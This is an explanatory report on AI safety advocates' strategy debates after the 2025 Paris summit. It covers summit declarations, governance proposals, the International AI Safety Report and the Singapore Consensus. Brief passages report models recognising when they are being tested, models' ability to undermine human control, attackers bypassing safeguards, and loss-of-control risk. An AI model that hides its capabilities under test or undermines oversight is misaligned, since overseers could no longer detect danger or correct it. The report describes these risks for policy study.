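# Strategy debates among AI safety advocates after the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

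## What happened in Paris, and how did safety advocates react?

AI safety advocates are researchers, think tanks and campaigners who want governments and companies to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. One of their main venues has been a series of intergovernmental summits, which governments began in order to address the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host in 2027. The French hosts of the Paris summit shifted the focus to investment and adoption, and advocates have disagreed since then about what to do next.

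### What Bletchley and Seoul had produced

The British government kept the Bletchley meeting small, at about 100 people from 30 countries. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most advanced models carried particular safety risks, including deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase refers to what advocates call loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Along with AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks, it is one of the main sources of what they call catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. The signatories also recognised the need to address bias, privacy and human rights, in a passage that *After the Summit* (2023) quotes. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*,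 from the British defence think tank RUSI, singles Bletchley out for taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that leading companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Britain and the United States then set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. By early 2025, an international network of these institutes had ten members. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which became the International AI Safety Report.

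The main result in Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies voluntarily promised to set risk thresholds and to publish safety frameworks in time for the French summit. Only one of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. As Dennis, Clifford and colleagues pointed out a month before Paris in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, the Chinese government did not sign the declaration that other governments issued in Seoul, so the consensus reached at Bletchley had already narrowed.

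A risk threshold is a limit agreed in advance. If tests show that a model has passed it, for instance by giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. This works only if there is a definition of the dangerous level, tests good enough to detect when a model reaches it, and a plan for responding. The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds, and advocates hoped that governments in Paris would begin to set common ones. In *AI risk thresholds*, written for the summit, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations urged governments to agree on concrete next steps and to borrow from civil nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have long had to decide how much risk is tolerable. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, asked for less, arguing that locking in the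 existing promises might matter more than strengthening them because demanding too much during a change of US president could drive participants away.

### The summit of 10–11 February 2025

The French organisers replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action" and widened the programme to five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety became one subject within the trust track. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the summit's size made agreement much harder but suited France's aim of attracting money.

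President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of about €109 billion for AI in France over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added €50 billion to the €150 billion that a group of European companies and investors had pledged. Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reported that in private, according to OpenAI executives, government leaders were also keener to discuss how to get data centres built than how to make AI safe.

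US Vice President JD Vance gave the summit's best-remembered speech. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the delegates, promising to talk about opportunity instead. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, and criticised European digital rules by name. He also suggested that calls for safety rules came from large companies that wanted to shut out smaller rivals. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford (2025), a forecaster who writes about AI policy, agreed with much of the speech, including its warnings about over-regulation and its insistence on protecting American chips and models from theft. But Wildeford thought Vance's claim about large companies was plainly wrong, since they mostly lobby against regulation.

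Safety researchers also went to Paris, but they mostly took part in side events. Around 100 of these ran over some ten days, and several dealt with frontier models and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who had chaired the International AI Safety Report, spoke at many of them. The report, published shortly before the summit, had its own side event. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI site, describes participants debating the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and warning that the question "how safe is safe enough?" has no purely technical answer. They saw these talks as the start of a process, but advocates had wanted an agreement.

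Companies did more to meet the Seoul commitments than the summit's programme suggested. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all published frameworks around this time, though xAI's was a draft. Wildeford considered it a milestone that every company investing billions in AI now had some voluntary commitment in place. The frameworks varied a great deal in quality. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi found serious attempts at a plan in Amazon's and Microsoft's documents, but disdain for the exercise in Meta's. Mistral, France's leading developer, had signed the commitments in Seoul but published no framework. CSIS reported that none of the companies presented a framework at the summit itself, where they promoted products instead.

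### What the Paris statement contained, and who signed it

On 7 February, before the leaders met, the Council of the European Union (2025) sent its delegations the text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, for adoption in Paris. The signatories set out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. They also backed a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

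The signatories used the words "safe, secure and trustworthy", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Thezvi's complaint, based on a leaked draft, that the text ignored even previous commitments was therefore a little too strong. But in the one paragraph on trust and safety, the only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content. They wrote nothing about loss of control, AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks, risk thresholds, safety institutes, or the International AI Safety Report, which many of the same governments had supported.

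Published counts of the signatories differ. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60: 58 countries (including the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. The press copy that the Élysée (2025) issued on the day lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also lists 15 international bodies and private organisations, from the UN to the software company Hugging Face. CSIS gave the total as 61. The Canadian list is cleaner than the Élysée's, so 58 is the better count of countries. It includes China, India and all 27 EU members, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or four other countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

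A spokesman for the British prime minister said Britain had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that Downing Street also said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The US government offered no immediate explanation. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Thezvi wrote that the US delegation had demanded that the text leave out existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and had then refused to sign because of the language on diversity. Thezvi is a hostile commentator, so the claim deserves some caution, though it fits what Vance said in his speech.

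The US and British refusals to sign the summit's non-binding statement did not show support for more safety, nor did they commit either government to a stronger text. The US government's public position was that leaders were already worrying too much. Britain's complaint was closer to the advocates' own, but days later ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a remit that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. A government can care about those threats without wanting international limits on frontier AI.

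### Who objected to what

Nearly everyone who criticised the summit said that it had missed an opportunity, but they had different opportunities in mind.

Bengio wrote that the science showed major risks on a time horizon that required leaders to take them "much more seriously". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also asked for urgency, but on a broader list of neglected topics: the risks of AI, the economic upheaval to come, and the need for democracies to keep their lead. Vance shared the last of these aims, which is in tension with the hope of bringing China into a common agreement.

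Others objected to the text of the declaration. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had urged countries not to sign. Tegmark later told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that countries had declined to sign because the declaration was weak. That is plausible for Britain but probably wrong for the United States, given its reported reasons for not signing.

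Shakeel Hashim, who had published the leaked draft, was angriest about the reversal. In Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, he argued that promises made in Seoul to develop concrete risk thresholds were dropped in Paris, while the French envoy Anne Bouverot dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". He concluded that the time for polite declarations and non-binding commitments was over. Wildeford's reaction was milder. He found the statement disappointing, was glad that the US and UK had not signed it, and thought the French investment was good in itself. He also expected the mood to change again, as it had every year since 2022.

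A separate group of critics cared mainly about power and the public interest. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates and supported the French plan for public interest AI. They feared that talk of an arms race would overwhelm the plan and benefit the few firms that control the infrastructure, and they wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all. They also objected to the prominence of military AI at the summit. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch attacked the belief that bigger models are better. AlgorithmWatch declined to join France's Coalition for Sustainable AI because the coalition's members accepted no enforceable obligations. Neither organisation's complaint was about loss of control. They and the safety advocates could agree that companies had too much influence in Paris, but a summit that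 satisfied one camp might well have left the other unhappy.

The French organisers had asked for opinions. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports on an online consultation of citizens, and The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes a parallel exercise that gathered the organisation recommendations from more than 200 experts in universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. The leaders mentioned neither exercise in their statement. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights group Access Now complained that few civil society organisations got into the official event and that technology companies were given the platform.

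In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was pleased. He regards existential risk as a distraction from real dangers and hoped that Paris would marginalise it for good. The real dangers he lists include unprecedented cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts. Most safety advocates would put both near the top of their own lists, and MacCarthy also wants government institutes to keep testing models. His dispute with them is about loss of control. He also wished that the US and UK had signed a statement, even though it left out weapons and cyberattacks along with the speculative risks.

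### Why the agenda changed

Rob Reich, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), named three causes of the shift: France's ambition to do more than regulate Californian companies, the open-source movement's success in redirecting the debate, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry weeks earlier. Others pointed to the new Trump administration, which had begun to withdraw its predecessor's AI safety measures in January. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described an international investment race that began in the same weeks, with $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project alone.

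The French citizens' consultation report of 21 November 2024 already called the Paris meeting a summit for AI action, about two months before DeepSeek's breakthrough and barely two weeks after the US election. Neither event can explain the name, and the decision to broaden the agenda was probably French from the start. DeepSeek and the new US administration better explain how far the tone shifted in February and why no large government pushed back. *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, from the British consultancy Public First, makes the related argument that what looked like a French diplomatic failure reflected forces at work almost since Bletchley.

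Critics' preferred explanation was French industrial policy. Hashim and thezvi both noted that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been Macron's digital minister, and thezvi accused the government of repeating the company's talking points. Neither writer showed that Mistral influenced the statement, and the hope of attracting €109 billion is enough of a motive without the company's influence.

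Advocates may also have misjudged the politics. On MacCarthy's account, officials in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears that sounded like science fiction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the flexible term "AI safety" to satisfy everyone. If so, the consensus at Bletchley was weaker than it looked, and was always likely to give way once leaders found growth and national rivalry more attractive to talk about. This is his interpretation, and he gives no evidence from the officials concerned. Some advocates did anticipate trouble. Dennis and colleagues warned in January that a wider agenda could dilute the focus on safety, and that the incoming US administration would respond better to talk of security. But they also wrongly expected safety to remain a core component of the Paris programme.

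## Should safety talks stay in the summits or move elsewhere?

After Paris, safety advocates had to decide whether to try to win back the agenda at the next summit, in New Delhi, or take safety talks to a smaller group of governments. People in this debate often confuse how many topics a forum covers with how many countries belong to it.

### The case for a separate channel

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in a commentary for RUSI that safety talks should move out of the summits. He expected advocates to try to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals, or to fit economic acceleration, extreme risks, diversity and social harms into one programme. He thought this would be a mistake, because the issues are easier to understand separately and combining them would sharpen tensions between the communities that care about each. He thought the likely result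 was a watered-down text that made no real progress on any of them.

His second step concerned the United States. He thought no international arrangement could realistically work without it. A process limited to the most advanced models does not require new rules across whole economies, so it threatens the deregulatory programme that Vance set out in Paris less than a broad agreement would. American officials should therefore find it easier to accept.

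He then proposed that the British and American institutes go first, because they had the strongest technical expertise and their countries hosted most of the leading companies. They would test models before release, "red-team" them (attack them deliberately to find weaknesses) and help companies improve their safety frameworks. Once this worked, they could bring in allies, perhaps through the network of safety institutes. States on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding of the risks, as Singapore had done in cybersecurity. Cooperation might start with countering criminals and other non-state groups, because China, the US and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to defend than such groups do.

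Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He also admitted that agreement among all the leading AI nations might seem nearly impossible and that Singapore's role could be harder than before. He suggested a major security incident might change governments' minds.

The plan to move safety talks out of the summits is weakest on China. Dennis and colleagues noted before Paris that the summit series was the only AI forum outside the UN in which China considered itself a founding member. Chinese officials sometimes attend G7 and OECD meetings but do not regard those bodies as legitimate places to settle global rules. Advocates who gave up on the summits would have to rebuild the connection with China made at Bletchley.

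### The case for a broad forum

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, welcomed France's wider agenda. Its representative sat on the summit's steering committee, so it had a stake in the summit. The organisation pointed to the thousands of people and hundreds of organisations that took part in the surrounding events, and to results that talks on frontier safety would probably not have produced. One was Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million for open datasets, smaller models and other public interest projects. Another was a corporate pledge on training and privacy at work, which also covered the people who label and clean data for AI systems, many of whom live in countries with no frontier company.

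Supporters of broad forums also appeal to legitimacy. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026) that governance should reflect "the priorities of all nations, not just the most technologically advanced". Frontier models can do damage in countries that didn't help build them, and governments have less reason to follow rules they had no part in writing.

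Partnership on AI conceded that the Paris statement was "high level" and asked how the summits were supposed to connect with the G7's code of conduct and the UN's work. It did not argue against separate talks on safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want the broad meetings to stop. They differed mainly over what the summits were for, and an obvious compromise was to divide the summits.

### Proposals to repair or divide the series

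Dennis and colleagues wanted to repair the summit series. They proposed giving it a clear scope, and thought the safety of advanced AI was the natural choice because no other international forum dealt only with that. They also wanted a regular schedule, hosts chosen two summits ahead, and public checks on whether companies and governments had kept earlier promises. They suggested that a country with frontier AI companies could host each summit jointly with a country that had none. They accepted that a wide agenda had benefits, such as bringing in India.

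*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) worked out the compromise in more detail, proposing two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. It would include the main companies and admit countries on criteria such as their AI capabilities or their jurisdiction over leading developers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1. The paper's 30 contributors included Bengio, several Chinese scholars and staff of Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

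The memo cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as a precedent for a clear scope. Its contributors acknowledged that a summit only about safety could look too negative, and that their own division was somewhat artificial. A harder problem is that Track 1 countries would choose the hosts and run the steering committee. Countries without frontier companies could attend but would have little say in how the summit worked.

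Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in another commentary for RUSI, supported the two-track idea as a way to avoid an "AI safety winter", in which safety research and diplomacy would go dormant. If the two-track approach failed, they suggested a new forum modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Governments sent technical experts there to share knowledge about civilian benefits, and the contact helped them discuss nuclear dangers during the Cold War. This is almost the reverse of Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice, because it uses the benefits to bring rivals together. Campos and Touzet also hoped that Britain and the EU would form a "risk management bloc". They thought Britain's refusal to sign in Paris could indicate a willingness to defend Bletchley's legacy.

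In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the Brussels-based European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) recommended that Europe combine ambition, partnership and enforcement. Europe should treat the new interest in growth as an opportunity, stay in the summit series despite its limitations because the series remained the "best hope" for international coordination, and refuse to weaken its digital laws under American pressure. Of the three, only enforcement could bind companies, and Europe can pursue it whatever happens at a summit.

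### New Delhi: more signatures, less about safety

About 300,000 people attended India's February 2026 summit, which Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called more of a trade show than a policy conference. The official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. (Other published totals differ slightly.) The endorsers include the US, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Turkey are not on the list.

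The governments gave safety one short section of their declaration, titled "Secure and Trusted AI". They recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, described a cautious tone on dangers from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

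The New Delhi Declaration was not binding, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticised it for lacking accountability mechanisms and any means of enforcement. Leading companies also signed a separate pair of commitments, but these were voluntary too, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris statement, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and asked governments to build binding law on them.

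The broad forum also fell short of its own standard of inclusion, because a long list of governments did not guarantee that other people had a say. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* asked future hosts to include civil society in designing the agenda, instead of giving it "last-day slots in off-center rooms".

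### Smaller groups: the institutes and the G7

The existing body closest to Ó hÉigeartaigh's channel is the network of government institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". A year later its members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it in a December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

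The US stayed in the network, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American officials would tolerate narrow technical work. But the network still had the same ten members, without China or India, so the planned expansion had not begun. The members exchange methods, and according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, they have since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice. This work could help governments agree on risk thresholds, because they would first need comparable tests. But it does not require companies to submit models for testing or delay releases.

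The G7, a club of seven wealthy democracies, went further in naming dangers. On 29 May 2026 its digital ministers acknowledged that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised to discuss, including with members of the institute network, how to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. American officials accepted this wording, probably because the group is small. A narrow agenda cannot explain it, since the same declaration covered small businesses, energy and children's safety online.

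When the G7 leaders met at Evian in France on 15–17 June, a dispute over access to AI models overshadowed safety. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security, and the company took them offline worldwide. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI division, Mistral and other developers joined the leaders for a working lunch. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere said he thought the consensus was that "we need something."

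The written result was modest. In one paragraph on frontier AI in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the G7 leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss opportunities and risks, and cyber experts to share information "as appropriate", but put no duties on companies. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report on techpartner.news, they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to restricted American models. The scheme could have real force because the US could make access conditional on good security, but Washington would make the decisions. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, noted that the arrangement excluded China and left open whether it could claim universal legitimacy.

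Dialogue with China has developed mostly outside formal diplomacy. Scientists from several countries agreed on research priorities in the 2025 Singapore Consensus, but this did not commit their governments. Americans and Chinese have also kept talking directly. *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (Brookings, 2026) describes Brookings' unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security and credits "mutual interest, not mutual trust" with sustaining them. That fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of why rivals might cooperate, though these talks did not need Singapore as an intermediary.

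### The UN Dialogue

The broadest forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met last. The UN General Assembly had set it up for governments and others to exchange practices and build common approaches. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations.

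The UN Dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary with no binding commitments. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Frontier safety was not among them. The Dialogue had also started without American support. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China backed a global framework and aligned itself with developing countries.

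In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation were shrinking. This is a good reason to keep it for countries outside the G7. But Dennis and colleagues had doubted that the UN could settle detailed technical agreements between major powers, and the first session gives little reason to think they were wrong.

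### Did wide support cost content?

| Text | Countries | US | China | Dangers of advanced AI named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Misuse and loss of control |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Threats to information integrity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | None |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | 7 | Yes | No | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological misuse |

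Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought wide endorsement of the New Delhi text, "especially from the US, which held out in Paris", showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The Indian government said it had delayed publication by a day to get as many signatures as possible. Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the US would almost certainly not have endorsed a text with any obligations.

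Still, the Paris statement was non-binding too, and the US refused to sign it, so weak content alone was not enough to secure the American signature in New Delhi. The US had other reasons to please its hosts there, since India joined an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains and the two countries signed their own AI declaration. Brookings also saw the signature as a possible sign that the US was open to voluntary cooperation. Most of the safety content had already been cut in Paris, before India began to collect signatures. At Bletchley, where the host wanted a text about frontier risks, 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed on much more.

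Britain refused to sign in Paris partly over national security, but it endorsed a text in New Delhi that did no more on the subject. This weakens Campos and Touzet's reading of the refusal as a defence of Bletchley.

### Geneva 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its priorities as using AI for prosperity and fostering trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in preparatory events, and the Swiss say they have kept the framework flexible enough to respond to new developments. The plans do not commit participants to an agreement on frontier AI.

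Some of the earlier advice has been followed. Hosts are now lined up two summits ahead, with the United Arab Emirates due to follow Switzerland in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). But Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up to the earlier memo, found that the series still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and each host's preferred agenda. They again argued for two tracks, so that a growing public event would not crowd out work on frontier AI. The preparatory events give advocates a chance to press for two tracks in Geneva, though France has since made the Paris Call of November 2026 outside the summit series.

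## What can scientific consensus achieve when governments disagree?

Governments have struggled to agree even on where to discuss frontier AI, but scientists from rival countries have kept writing together about its dangers. Some advocates treat this collaboration as a strategy in its own right. They reason that even if ministers will not accept common rules, researchers can still give them a shared account of the problem to use when the politics changes.

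Efforts to build scientific consensus have produced two main series of documents. The International AI Safety Report assesses what researchers know about the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and the available safeguards. The Singapore Consensus sets out what they still need to find out.

### How the Report works

Since Bletchley, Britain has done the most to keep the Report going. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the latest edition and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), he wrote that Britain's agreement to give the scientists complete independence mattered.

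Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. China's first nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the United States chose an official from its Commerce Department. Panel members, senior scientists, civil society groups and AI companies comment on drafts, and the writers then decide what to change. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

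This makes it easy for a government to take part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy, and the text may not represent the views of the governments that supported it. A country that "backs" the Report has therefore nominated an expert and let its name appear, but it has not accepted the findings or promised to act on them.

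The Report also makes no policy recommendations of its own. That probably helps explain how China, Saudi Arabia and the EU can all appear in one document, since they would not have agreed on what to do. But it also lets governments praise the Report and then ignore it. France's AI minister co-signed a foreword that called the first edition a foundation for discussions at the Paris summit, and the summit's statement weeks later did not mention it. India's technology minister highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments in a foreword to the second edition, but the New Delhi Declaration contained neither.

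### The evidence dilemma

The Report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence of harm takes time to collect. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary and can be hard to remove, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or unable to prevent the harm.

The first edition had a version of this problem. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. They included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

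Bengio described two kinds of policy that may ease the dilemma. One sets risk thresholds, like those promised in Seoul, so that evidence of danger triggers a safeguard. The other requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The two differ most when evidence is missing, because the first then allows the model to stay on the market while the second keeps it off. The Report does not recommend one over the other, though many advocates consider this the main question.

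Some companies have already acted early on incomplete evidence about biological weapons. In January 2025, the Report noted that one company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, though the companies had no proof that an attack would follow. The safeguards were voluntary, and a competitor could have decided not to add them.

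### From the first edition to the second

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries on the advisory panel | 30 | 29 |
| United States on the panel | Yes | No |
| China on the panel | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Wide, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

The second edition was narrower, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel and partly because the evidence dilemma is worst where the least is known. It added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Both editions said that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. But the 2026 edition also reported that models more often recognised when they were being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

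A yearly report was also too slow, so the team issued two shorter updates to *International AI Safety Report 2025* in between. In the October 2025 update, on capabilities, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that the length of software task an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight) could complete half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. In the November update, on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time if they had ten attempts.

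The panel for the 2026 edition has members from 29 countries, the same as in 2025 except for the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from another international project. The United States was listed in the first edition under the Biden administration, as the writing ended before Donald Trump returned to office.

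The Report recommended no policy and imposed no obligations on the US, yet the US government declined to put its name to it in the same month that it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. As in Paris, the lack of obligations was not enough to secure US support. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that neutral science would keep every government involved.

American experts still took part in the second edition. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley helped write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The contributors also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Two professors from Tsinghua University in China served as senior advisers. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had reviewed the first edition, but no Chinese company appears among the reviewers of the second.

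### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. A planning committee drafted the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) from existing reviews, including Bengio's Report, and revised it after several rounds of comments. The paper leaves out policy research and covers only technical work on making AI more trustworthy, as opposed to more powerful.

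They grouped this work into three areas: risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. Suppose a company is building a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Research on risk assessment would improve the tests of how much help it gives, and let outsiders check the results without being able to steal the model. Development research would look for ways to specify how the model should behave, build it to do so, and verify the result. Research on control would improve the tools for monitoring the model once it was in use and for stepping in when something went wrong.

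A second meeting followed on 18–19 May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and the new edition came out in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) expanded societal resilience from a small part of the third area into a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. Resilience includes patching critical infrastructure faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping institutions recover from disruption. The new edition was also more urgent in tone than the Report five months earlier. The contributors warned that a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible "within months or years", and that models' ability to undermine human control had become a major obstacle to safety testing in practice.

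A companion report goes beyond research to current practice, with ten principles for managing AI agents. Three apply to design. An agent should have only the access it needs (least privilege), people should be able to tell whose agent it is (traceable identity), and records should show what it did (auditability). Before deployment, developers should validate the agent, test it against attackers (adversarial resilience) and check that groups of agents remain stable when they interact. During operation, the last four principles call for ongoing assurance, the ability to interrupt the agent, behaviour people can understand (legibility), and human oversight. The contributors say some of these principles are fairly easy to apply with existing tools, while the methods for groups of agents are still a subject of research.

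Defenders of the strategy can point to the list of contributors. The 2026 list includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. None of the four Chinese companies was on the 2025 list. They were added in a year when, according to Brookings, the US-China divide was widening and Beijing was building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. However, neither edition lists anyone from a US federal agency, and the 2025 contributors took part as individuals who did not necessarily speak for their employers.

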